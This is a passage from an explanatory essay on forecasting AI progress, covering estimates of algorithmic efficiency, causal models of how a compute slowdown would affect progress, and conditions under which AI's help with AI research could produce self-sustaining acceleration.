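| Epoch AI | whole stack, best guess | 10× | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | catch-up | 16× (median), 60× (headline) | 2 to 200 |

### Developers choose their compute

Developers clearly differ in how good their methods are in a given year, but the equation that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted makes the quality of methods depend only on the date. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one developer, after adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

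These differences bias the estimate if they are related to the size of the training run; otherwise they only add noise. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that they are related, because developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If the developers with the best methods also do the largest runs, the fit attributes some of the effect of their methods to scale, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. The estimate is too high if better methods go with smaller runs, which could happen if developers who are already ahead see no need to pay for a huge run.

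Whitfill simulated the problem using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and method quality was +0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. At stronger correlations, the estimates were off by as much as a factor of about four. All these figures depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much methods vary.

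Some evidence suggests that the error makes the estimate too high. Controlled experiments that hold methods fixed put the Chinchilla exponent on data at about 0.37, while the 2024 study's fit gave 0.04. The estimated rate of progress, expressed as the logarithm of the yearly factor, has this exponent in its denominator, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Applying the correction to the whole estimate would cut progress from 3 times a year to about 1.13. Whitfill calls this a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. A rate that low is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on the MMLU benchmark. Epoch AI calculates that this improvement implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year.

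Estimating k within a single model family, as in the worked example, removes much of this bias because the methods don't vary with size. But the estimate then depends on just twelve LLaMA models. Experiments that assign compute or methods at random would provide better evidence, but frontier-scale runs are too expensive to repeat for this purpose.

### Gains that grow with scale

Effective compute treats a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier, so one that saves two thirds of the compute in a small run is assumed to save two thirds in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments on whether this holds. The researchers removed modern improvements from a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their gains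 also overlapped, so all the changes since the LSTM, the main architecture before transformers, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although their separate gains multiply to 21.7.

The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. They extrapolated that, at 2023 training budgets, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla finding that developers should spend more of their compute on data and less on parameters contributed another factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. The other improvements they counted contributed a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023, and the two scale-dependent changes account for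 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20 times.

These results make it hard to separate compute from algorithms even in principle. Suppose a new algorithm multiplies effective compute by 10 in a small run and by 50 in a run 100 times larger. A developer who moves from the old algorithm in the small run to the new one in the large run increases effective compute by a factor of 100 × 50 = 5,000. If the developer switches algorithms first, algorithms contribute a factor of 10 and compute a factor of 500. If the developer scales up first, compute contributes 100 and algorithms 50. Both splits multiply to 5,000, and the data give no reason to prefer either. The accounting identity still holds for each model, but a forecaster can no longer project separate trends for its two factors.

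The measured rate also depends on the reference algorithm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever-larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network handles each token. Their efficiency stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, but relative to LSTMs it grows 63% a year, even though no new algorithms are introduced during the series. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the resulting error as mistaking one algorithm's growing advantage for a steady flow of new ones.

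The size of the effect is much less certain than the logic. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the researchers extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The historical data can't resolve this uncertainty, because the versions of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' model with changing scaling exponents fitted almost as well as the version with fixed multipliers.

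Scale dependence also explains earlier progress better than recent progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found almost the same scaling exponent for modern transformers as for transformers without the post-2017 improvements. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change between 2022 and 2025 in how strongly compute raises scores. The switch from LSTMs to transformers can therefore account for much of the progress up to 2023, but not for gains among models that were all transformers.

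### Better data counted as better algorithms

Better training data could account for some of those later gains. The residual includes any such gains because a model trained on cleaner or better-chosen text reaches a given score with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues say their method can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

Epoch AI argues that data may account for most of the progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in that time, yet the two designs are not very different. Over the same period, developers moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do. They now spend billions of dollars on data. Capabilities also kept rising in a year when training compute grew little, and improvements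 in data explain this more easily than algorithms whose gains depend on scale.

Direct measurements are less dramatic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a large comparison in which one newly filtered dataset gave a tenfold gain in efficiency, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find fast progress, so Epoch AI isn't fully convinced that data can explain the total. A cleaner test, which nobody has published at frontier scale, would train an old and a new model design on both an old and a new dataset, all with the same compute.

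The distinction matters for forecasting because data and algorithms can have different limits. A better algorithm usually helps with every task, while data that experts write for particular tasks may help mainly with those tasks and similar benchmarks. If efficiency gains come mainly from data, a forecast based on past gains may be right about benchmark scores but too optimistic about other work.

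### Three times or ten times a year

The catch-up figures of 16 and 60 don't apply to a forecast of the frontier, but the remaining central estimates still differ enough to dominate the result. Over five years, algorithmic efficiency grows 243-fold (2.4 OOM) at 3 times a year and 100,000-fold (5 OOM) at 10 times a year. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute rises by 8.5 OOM in five years at the higher rate and in 7.2 years at the lower one. In a model with a fixed compute requirement, such as the Direct Approach or Bio Anchors (whose assumed rate Epoch AI considers too low), that difference directly changes the forecast date.

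It need not affect a forecast of capability scores if the efficiency rate and the slope k come from the same fit. In the worked example, a slope of 0.20 gave algorithmic progress of 3x a year, and a slope of 0.12 gave 20x. Both versions forecast the same gain of 0.55 points a year as long as compute keeps growing fivefold, because a higher efficiency rate comes with a smaller gain from each OOM. A forecaster who combines the high rate from one study with the high slope from another loses this offset and will predict far too much progress.

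The two versions' forecasts start to differ once compute leaves its trend. If training compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same pace, the version with the low slope would forecast a gain of 0.36 points a year and the one with the high slope 0.23. Scale dependence would lower both figures, because part of the improvement in methods would stop when compute stopped growing.

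## Building a causal model, and what it says if compute growth slows

Whether methods would keep improving if compute stopped growing depends on what causes them to improve. Forecasters using an accounting model can only assume an answer, but those building a theory-based (causal) model have to state how research works and calculate what follows. This takes six steps: choose the outcome, draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, write equations for the arrows, set the parameters from data, solve the equations, and then change one input and solve again.

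*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a research note that Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker published in November 2025, uses a causal model small enough to explain step by step. Its outcome variable is METR's 50% time horizon. In the model, training compute and algorithmic efficiency directly affect the time horizon, and experimental compute directly affects algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency also affects its own growth, because past discoveries affect how hard the next ones are to make.

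Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. The model has no arrow from researchers to algorithms, or from better AI back to research. Compute could also have more than two roles. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), compute runs AI systems that do research labour, and the paper leaves a full account of all the roles to future work.

Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of each arrow as an elasticity. The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% more experimental compute eventually raises efficiency by 0.7%, and 1% more efficiency lengthens the time horizon by 0.45%, then 1% more experimental compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.3%.

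### The Jones equation

The arrow from experiments to algorithms needs an equation, and most models of AI research use Jones's. With experimental compute E in place of research labour, it is

dA/dt = θ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency A rises, and θ is a constant. The elasticity λ is below 1 if simultaneous experiments partly duplicate one another, and a positive β again means that ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

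g_A = θ × E^λ / A^β

More experimental compute raises the growth rate, while a higher A, which results from past success, lowers it. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate for a given amount of compute.

Now let experimental compute grow at a steady rate g_E. The numerator then grows at λ × g_E and the denominator at β × g_A. If the denominator grows faster, g_A falls, and if the numerator grows faster, g_A rises. Either way, the growth rate settles where the two are equal:

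g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

In the long run, then, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth rate of its inputs and doesn't depend on the size of the research budget. A developer with an enormous but constant supply of experimental compute would keep finding improvements, but the yearly percentage gain would shrink towards zero.

The result also makes it easy to estimate the ratio λ/β from steady growth trends. If compute grows fivefold a year (0.70 OOM) and algorithmic efficiency threefold (0.48 OOM), then λ/β is 0.48/0.70, or 0.68, assuming that experimental compute has grown as fast as training compute. Steady trends can't determine λ and β separately, because a λ of 0.68 with a β of 1 fits them exactly as well as a λ of 0.34 with a β of 0.5.

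Jones's equation may also be a poor guide to AI research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that economists developed the equation for inputs and productivity that grow by a few per cent a year. At an AI company, the inputs can double or more in a year.

### Halving the growth of compute

Suppose training compute and experiment compute both start growing half as fast, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. Each then grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, per year instead of 5.

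In an accounting model, algorithmic efficiency keeps its own trend, so effective compute grows by 0.35 + 0.48 = 0.83 OOM a year. In the causal model, efficiency growth eventually halves too, so the total approaches 0.35 + 0.24 = 0.59 OOM a year. Over five years, the accounting model's rate gives 4.1 OOM (about 13,600-fold growth), and the causal model's eventual rate gives 2.9 OOM (about 870-fold). Without a slowdown, both models would give 5.9 OOM.

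The slowdown in algorithms takes time to arrive. On the day compute growth falls, developers still have all the experimental compute they had the day before, and no more of the easy ideas have gone. Efficiency therefore still grows threefold a year at first. Its growth rate then declines as ideas get harder to find and the supply of experiments no longer grows fast enough to compensate. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the Jones model gives the speed of the adjustment:

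rate of change of ln(g_A) = λ × g_E − β × g_A

With β = 1, λ = 0.68 and A equal to 1 when the slowdown begins, A equals 2 × 3^(t/2) − 1 after t years.

| Years since the slowdown | Growth in algorithmic efficiency that year | Total growth in effective compute, accounting (OOM) | Causal, with the lag (OOM) | Causal, at the long-run rate (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5× | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
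| 2 | 2.0× | 1.65 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 1.9× | 2.48 | 2.02 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 1.8× | 3.31 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 1.8× | 4.13 | 3.23 | 2.94 |

With the lag, the five-year total is 3.2 OOM instead of 2.9. The lag is longer when β is small, and the total rises to 3.4 OOM if β is 0.5. If λ can't exceed 1, β can be at most about 1.5, which gives a total of 3.1 OOM. So uncertainty about the exponent β changes the forecast by about 0.3 OOM, less than the 0.7 to 1.0 OOM difference between the accounting and causal models.

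In the first year, though, the two models differ by only 0.09 OOM, or about 20%. Published estimates of algorithmic progress are uncertain by far more than that, so a short slowdown would do little to show which model is right.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ignore the lag because its half-life is only months while compute grows this fast. With β = 1, the half-life is about 8 months at the old growth rates and lengthens to 15 months after the halving, because slower input growth also slows the adjustment. The lag is worth including in a forecast of two or three years.

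### From compute growth to time horizon

To forecast the time horizon Y, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker add a second equation. It makes the horizon a function of effective compute, with C for training compute:

Y = F(A × C)

They don't specify F beyond assuming that it is smooth. In growth rates, the equation becomes

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon to effective compute. The Jones result replaces g_A with (λ/β) × g_E. The note also assumes that training and experimental compute remain fixed shares of a developer's total research and development (R&D) compute, so both grow at the same rate, g_R&D. That leaves

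g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_R&D

The time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If the equation is right, γ must have been constant too, which makes F a power law. As long as F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so the horizon's doubling time would go from 7 months to 14.

A forecaster who accepts this argument doesn't need separate values for γ, λ and β. They can divide past horizon growth by past compute growth and multiply the result by future compute growth.

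But the two historical trends can't establish that argument, because anything else that grew exponentially in those years, such as research staff or spending on data, would track the time horizon about as well.

### How well the evidence supports it

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested one prediction, that γ is constant. If it is, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line within each family of models trained by the same methods at different sizes, and the slope should be the same for every family. They used two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred the time horizons of most of the models from benchmark scores. They measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does.

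Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own baseline, a single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained 91% of the remaining variation. The trend flattened at the largest sizes, possibly because Meta trained its large and small Llama models on the same amount of text, which is an inefficient use of compute. Adjusting for this inefficiency raised the explained share to 95%. The estimated γ is 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

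The straight line is reasonable evidence about F over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute, though it comes from only two families and some flattening remains. But the test holds algorithms fixed, so it checks only the effect of training compute on time horizon, which an accounting forecaster could also accept. The disagreement is over the effect of experimental compute on algorithms, and the test provides no evidence about that.

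Epoch AI noted in its discussion of training data that capabilities kept rising in a recent year when training compute grew little, which fits poorly with strict proportionality. The causal model could explain this if experimental compute kept growing, but outsiders have too little data to check whether it did.

### Delays under OpenAI's compute plans

To turn the equation into dates, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, they used the company's spending projections, reported by the news site The Information. They assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that, and that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

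In this scenario, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than if the compute trend had continued. The delay is about two years for one-week tasks at the same reliability and seven years for one-month tasks at 80% reliability. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth has slowed.

These dates depend heavily on the flattening at the top of the test data. When the researchers let γ decline as compute grows, the fit improved slightly, to 97% of variation explained, and the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. They therefore regard the delays in their main results as lower bounds if returns to compute are diminishing.

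The delays also depend on the assumption that time horizons double every seven months until compute growth slows. If the apparently faster recent growth in time horizons continues, AI will reach some of these milestones before the slowdown, which therefore won't delay them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

Compute growth could plausibly slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the result. So far, though, Epoch AI has found that the evidence of slowing growth in chip sales since 2024 is not statistically significant.

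Developers might also protect their largest training runs by diverting compute from experiments. Epoch AI expects that they could keep training compute growing fivefold annually for another year or two by giving it a larger share of the total. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. From there, with total compute growing 2.2 times a year, fivefold growth in training compute would take its share to 22% after one year and 50% after two, and a third year would require more than the total.

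Experimental compute would meanwhile grow by a factor of 1.9 in the first year and 1.4 in the second. In the causal model, this strategy keeps effective compute high for a while but makes the later slowdown in algorithmic progress worse. An accounting model includes the benefit of the larger training runs but leaves out the strategy's effect on algorithmic progress.

### If researchers are the limiting input

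All these results depend on the assumption that experimental compute is the limiting input, which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker chose partly because it simplifies the mathematics. In an appendix, they add human researchers, L, by replacing E in the Jones equation with E^(1−α) × L^α. The long-run growth rate becomes

g_A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × g_E + α × g_L]

The exponent α is the weight on labour. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the weight on each input equals that input's share of the budget. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up between 59% and 75% of OpenAI's budget, with a central value of 67%, and that staff numbers grow 2.3 times a year. The table repeats the calculation with compute growth halved for several weights, keeping staff growth at 2.3 times a year. For each weight, λ/β is set to reproduce threefold algorithmic progress before the slowdown.

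| Weight on experimental compute | Weight on researchers | Growth in effective compute after the slowdown, long-run (OOM a year) | Over five years, without the lag (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.59 | 2.9 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.64 | 3.2 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.71 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 4.1 |

If the causal model puts all the weight on researchers, it gives exactly the same answer as the accounting model. Using the accounting model to forecast the effects of a compute slowdown therefore implies the causal claim that developers would find better algorithms just as fast with fewer experiments.

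Whitfill, Snodin and Becker calculate that, with labour included, halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They give labour a weight of 0.67, but in Ho and Whitfill's work that is the weight on compute. Correcting the weights makes the cut 47% or 48%, so the error hardly matters. They add that hiring would probably slow along with compute, since the same investment pays for both, and in that case the cut would be 50% again.

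AI systems that do research would weaken the result further, because the supply of labour could then grow without more hiring. The model leaves out the feedback loop needed to represent this.

The weights could also change as compute becomes scarce. How they change depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily researchers and compute can replace each other. Extra researchers can make up for missing compute when the elasticity is well above 1, but not when it is close to 0. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of their equation gave 2.58, and the other gave −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

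The first version uses raw compute as the input. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it per employee, as they would if the two were substitutes. The second version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, which depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the largest models kept growing. On this measure, compute and labour look like complements.

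The second result implies that a general slowdown in compute growth wouldn't slow algorithmic progress, although the result may seem to support the idea that compute limits research. If growth in research and training compute slows equally, their ratio stays the same, so the company can run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Progress would slow only if the company moved compute from experiments to training runs.

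Neither estimate deserves much weight. The dataset has only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

### Other evidence on whether compute limits research

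Records of past discoveries suggest that many algorithms took little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. Half would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or on hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips. Among innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. Even with compute growth halved, as in the worked example, available compute would slightly more than double each year.

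Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The count of innovations shows that research can continue when compute is scarce, but half of the innovations may supply much less than half of the gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, two changes account for most of the gain.

That paper's evidence of scale dependence also supports the slowdown result, because slower compute growth would reduce the gains from algorithms that researchers have already found. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which T is training compute:

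capability = min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't increase capability until compute catches up. Capability then depends on T², so halving the growth of compute in OOMs immediately halves the growth of capability, without the lag in the Jones equation.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that this pattern would persist. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have ever more compute. If they expected a long shortage, they would have reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

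METR examined Anthropic from the inside in October 2026 and, according to Globaia, found no clear bottleneck in compute, algorithms or data over the following 12 months. The public can't check this judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Data that would settle the question

The most direct test is an experiment inside an AI company. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much algorithmic progress each budget produces. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well, which would show how far compute and labour can replace each other. This would be expensive, and they mention a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of human labour.

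Their cheapest suggestion is to survey research managers about how much more progress they would make with double the researchers, the compute, or both. The top row of the table would be close to right if doubling compute alone gave almost as much progress as doubling both, and the accounting forecast would be close to right if doubling researchers alone did.

Companies could also publish how much compute they use for experiments each year. Outside forecasters could then use those figures instead of assuming that experiment compute grows in step with training compute, and a change in its growth would be a useful natural experiment. Small-scale trials may not answer the question for the largest models. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing whether an algorithm still works at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run.

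## Adding the effect of AI on AI research

A forecast with fixed trends can't show AI speeding up its own development. If the forecast assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, efficiency grows at that rate both before and after AI can do a researcher's job. The forecaster can raise the rate by hand, but then the acceleration is an input to the forecast, not a result. A causal model can generate an acceleration if it has an arrow from AI capabilities back to research. The model of compute slowdowns lacks this arrow. Adding it completes a feedback loop in which more capable AI raises research output, which raises algorithmic efficiency, which makes the next AI more capable.

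The loop works against the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Suppose staff and compute stay constant and only algorithmic efficiency, A, changes. Let E be the percentage by which the yearly increase in A rises when A rises by 1%, counting both the help from better AI and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(E−1). In each case in the table, A starts out growing threefold a year.

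| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | E = 0.5 | E = 1 | E = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2.4× | 3× | 3.5× |
| Year 2 | 1.8× | 3× | 5.2× |
| Year 3 | 1.6× | 3× | 12× |

An accounting model gives the same answer as the middle column, so with constant staff and compute it amounts to assuming that E is exactly 1. If E is 1.2, A becomes infinite in the equation after about four and a half years. Real research would reach some limit before then, but the difference between the columns is already large by the third year.

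### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for the case in which E is above 1. AI progress then speeds up even if outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute, don't grow. They avoid the more familiar term "recursive self-improvement" because people mean different things by it. According to a METR note, some apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous. Even a company with no human researchers would slow down if new ideas got harder to find faster than its AI improved.

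To make the condition measurable, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experimental compute and AI research labour into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then has three parts:

return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the ratio λ/β from the Jones equation, and the other two parts are elasticities. The product of all three is the size of the improvement after one pass around the loop, relative to the improvement that started it. Suppose a discovery raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%. This raises capabilities, which raises research effort, which eventually raises efficiency again. If the product is 1.2, the second round adds 1.2%, the third adds 1.44%, and the improvements keep growing. If it is 0.6, the second round adds 0.6%, the third adds 0.36%, and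 the total, including the first 1%, levels off at 2.5%. Even below the threshold, the loop therefore makes progress faster than it would be without AI's help, as long as staff or compute keep growing.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently derived a similar threshold from the mathematics of stability. He calculates a number that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic by multiplying the gain in research productivity from better AI by the share of that gain that survives development, then dividing by the rate at which progress gets harder. If one step in capability raises research productivity by 30%, half of the gain survives testing and integration, and research gets 10% harder, the number is 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1.5. Because this is above 1, small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next.

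In Burtsev's basic model, more money or compute makes progress faster without changing the reproduction number, because it speeds up the gains and the growing difficulty equally. Fast progress is therefore not enough to show self-amplification. A developer can also be just over the threshold for self-amplification for some time before its benchmark scores show anything unusual. The time needed to build each new model also limits the speed of amplification. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, an initial advantage takes at least about ten months to double, however much research the company does.

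Burtsev also applies the condition to several developers at once. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 by itself, and improvements passing between them contribute another 0.4 in each direction. Neither company meets the condition alone, but the combined number is 1.1. Measurements from a single company could miss this kind of acceleration.

### Fifteen per cent per ECI point

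Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They calculate the growth of research effort by averaging the growth of each research input, weighted by its share of spending. This is growth accounting, again using shares of spending in place of elasticities.

They take the number of human researchers and the amount of experimental compute to be tripling every year, so research effort also triples, however the two are weighted. There is no public data on spending for the third input, the compute that runs AI for research, and they assume that its share is still small. With algorithmic efficiency also tripling, the return to research is 1. This number is central to the causal model, but it comes from dividing one accounting estimate by another, so an error in either estimate changes it.

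Epoch AI's data can be used to estimate how capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency. Ten times the effective compute adds about 15 points to the published ECI, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm. The published index uses larger units than the capability scores in the earlier worked example, and its best score rises by about 15 points a year. The condition holds if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the condition to hold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

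A rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's technical staff later estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

That figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it refers to people's own work, which is only part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one third and experimental compute two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for OpenAI, quadrupling the output of labour multiplies research effort by only 1.6. The gain per point is then about 3%.

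But the condition depends on the gain from the next point, and when gains are rising, the past average understates it. In Anthropic's earlier staff survey, from September 2025, the median reported speed-up was only 1.25 times, even though the survey covered heavy users of the company's coding tool. Most of the reported gain therefore came later in the period.

The 15% threshold also depends on the estimates behind it. Changing the growth rates gives these results:

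| Assumption | Return to research | ECI points from ten times the effective compute | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' calibration | 1 | 15 | 15% |
| Research effort grows 5× a year | 0.68 | 15 | 23% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year | 2.1 | 15 | 7% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year, with fewer points per OOM | 2.1 | 8.8 | 12% |

The third row, which uses a different published figure for algorithmic progress, combines a high efficiency rate with a high slope. With training compute growing fivefold, those values imply that the ECI would rise by about 25 points a year, far above the actual 15. The row's threshold falls below the 9% estimate, which appears to reverse the conclusion, but the last row corrects for the excess growth and puts the threshold at 12%.

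Even after the correction, the estimate is close to the threshold, given how little data supports either. METR's note, by two of the researchers behind the calibration, describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft. The calibration supports the view that AI's help with research has so far been too weak to sustain an acceleration, but it can't rule out crossing the threshold within a few more generations of models.

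### Bottlenecks and narrow acceleration

Crossing the threshold may be temporary, because the elasticities can fall. AI research labour adds less and less if human judgement or experimental compute doesn't keep up. Better algorithms may also stop improving capabilities if training compute or high-quality data runs short.

Uneven progress can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that developing a model requires two processes that each cost $1 million in compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper lowers the total from $2 million to $1.1 million, a 1.8-fold gain. Making it free would give only a twofold gain, and progress would then stop until AI could improve the other process. Some processes also have fixed limits; for example, code that already uses half of a chip's peak capacity can at most double in speed.

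AI's ability to improve algorithms may also accelerate while its other abilities do not. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that improve algorithms narrow capabilities and those that raise economic output broad capabilities. Of the two, only narrow capabilities affect whether algorithmic progress accelerates. The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate has an additional term, which measures how their response to better algorithms changes as algorithms improve. If E is 1.2 and this term is −0.3, the sum is 0.9, so algorithmic progress speeds up while progress in broad capabilities slows down.

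They think that in the near term, a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one, concentrated in tasks that computers can check, such as software and mathematics. Scores on coding tests might then overstate how fast AI is improving at other work. Narrow progress could still speed up improvement elsewhere, for example if AI found an algorithm that let models learn from far less data.

Unlike bottlenecks, feedback through the economy speeds up AI progress. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute and data to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calibration, mainly for simplicity and because the larger economic effects take longer. A developer with fast-growing revenue could therefore see more acceleration than the 15% condition implies.

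### The Full Takeoff Model

A threshold shows whether the loop can sustain itself, but not when AI will reach a given level. For that, forecasters simulate the loop year by year. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023, was an early simulation of this kind. It divides the research behind AI software and hardware into many tasks and assigns each an amount of effective compute at which AI can take it over. Each time step of the simulation then does the following:

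1. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines the share of tasks that AI can perform.
2. It combines that share with the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers to get the total input to research.
3. It uses a version of the Jones equation to turn that input into better software.
4. It multiplies software efficiency by training compute, which gives the effective compute for the next step.

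Automation has a much larger effect near the end of this process. Suppose that every research task is necessary and AI does the automated ones at no cost, so people can spend all their time on the rest. Automating 20% of the tasks then makes research 1.25 times as fast, automating half makes it twice as fast, and automating 95% makes it 20 times as fast. The gains are smaller if experiments also limit the pace of research.

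The most important parameter for the speed of this transition is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's central estimate of the gap was four orders of magnitude, and his median time for crossing it was three years. An accounting model with training compute growing fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold a year would cross the same gap in 3.4 years, so the three-year median alone is not a sign of strong feedback. But Davidson expected slower underlying growth than that, so feedback contributed more to his forecast than this comparison suggests. His model originally gave a date of 2040 for AI that can do everything people can, and later reruns with faster growth rates give earlier dates.

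The size of the gap is a judgement, because nobody can observe how much compute the hardest tasks will need. Widening it to 6 OOM would lengthen the accounting model's crossing time to about five years. In the simulation, the effect of a wider gap also depends on which tasks are harder. A few very hard tasks at the end would delay full automation but preserve most of the earlier speed-up.

### The AI Futures Model

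The AI Futures Model, first released in December 2025, replaces the guess about compute requirements with measurements of what AI can already do. It also separates two research skills. Automating coding lets a company run experiments faster, while automating "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions and interpret results, lets it learn more from each experiment.

The model divides progress into milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The model then estimates how quickly AI improves once people are no longer needed for research.

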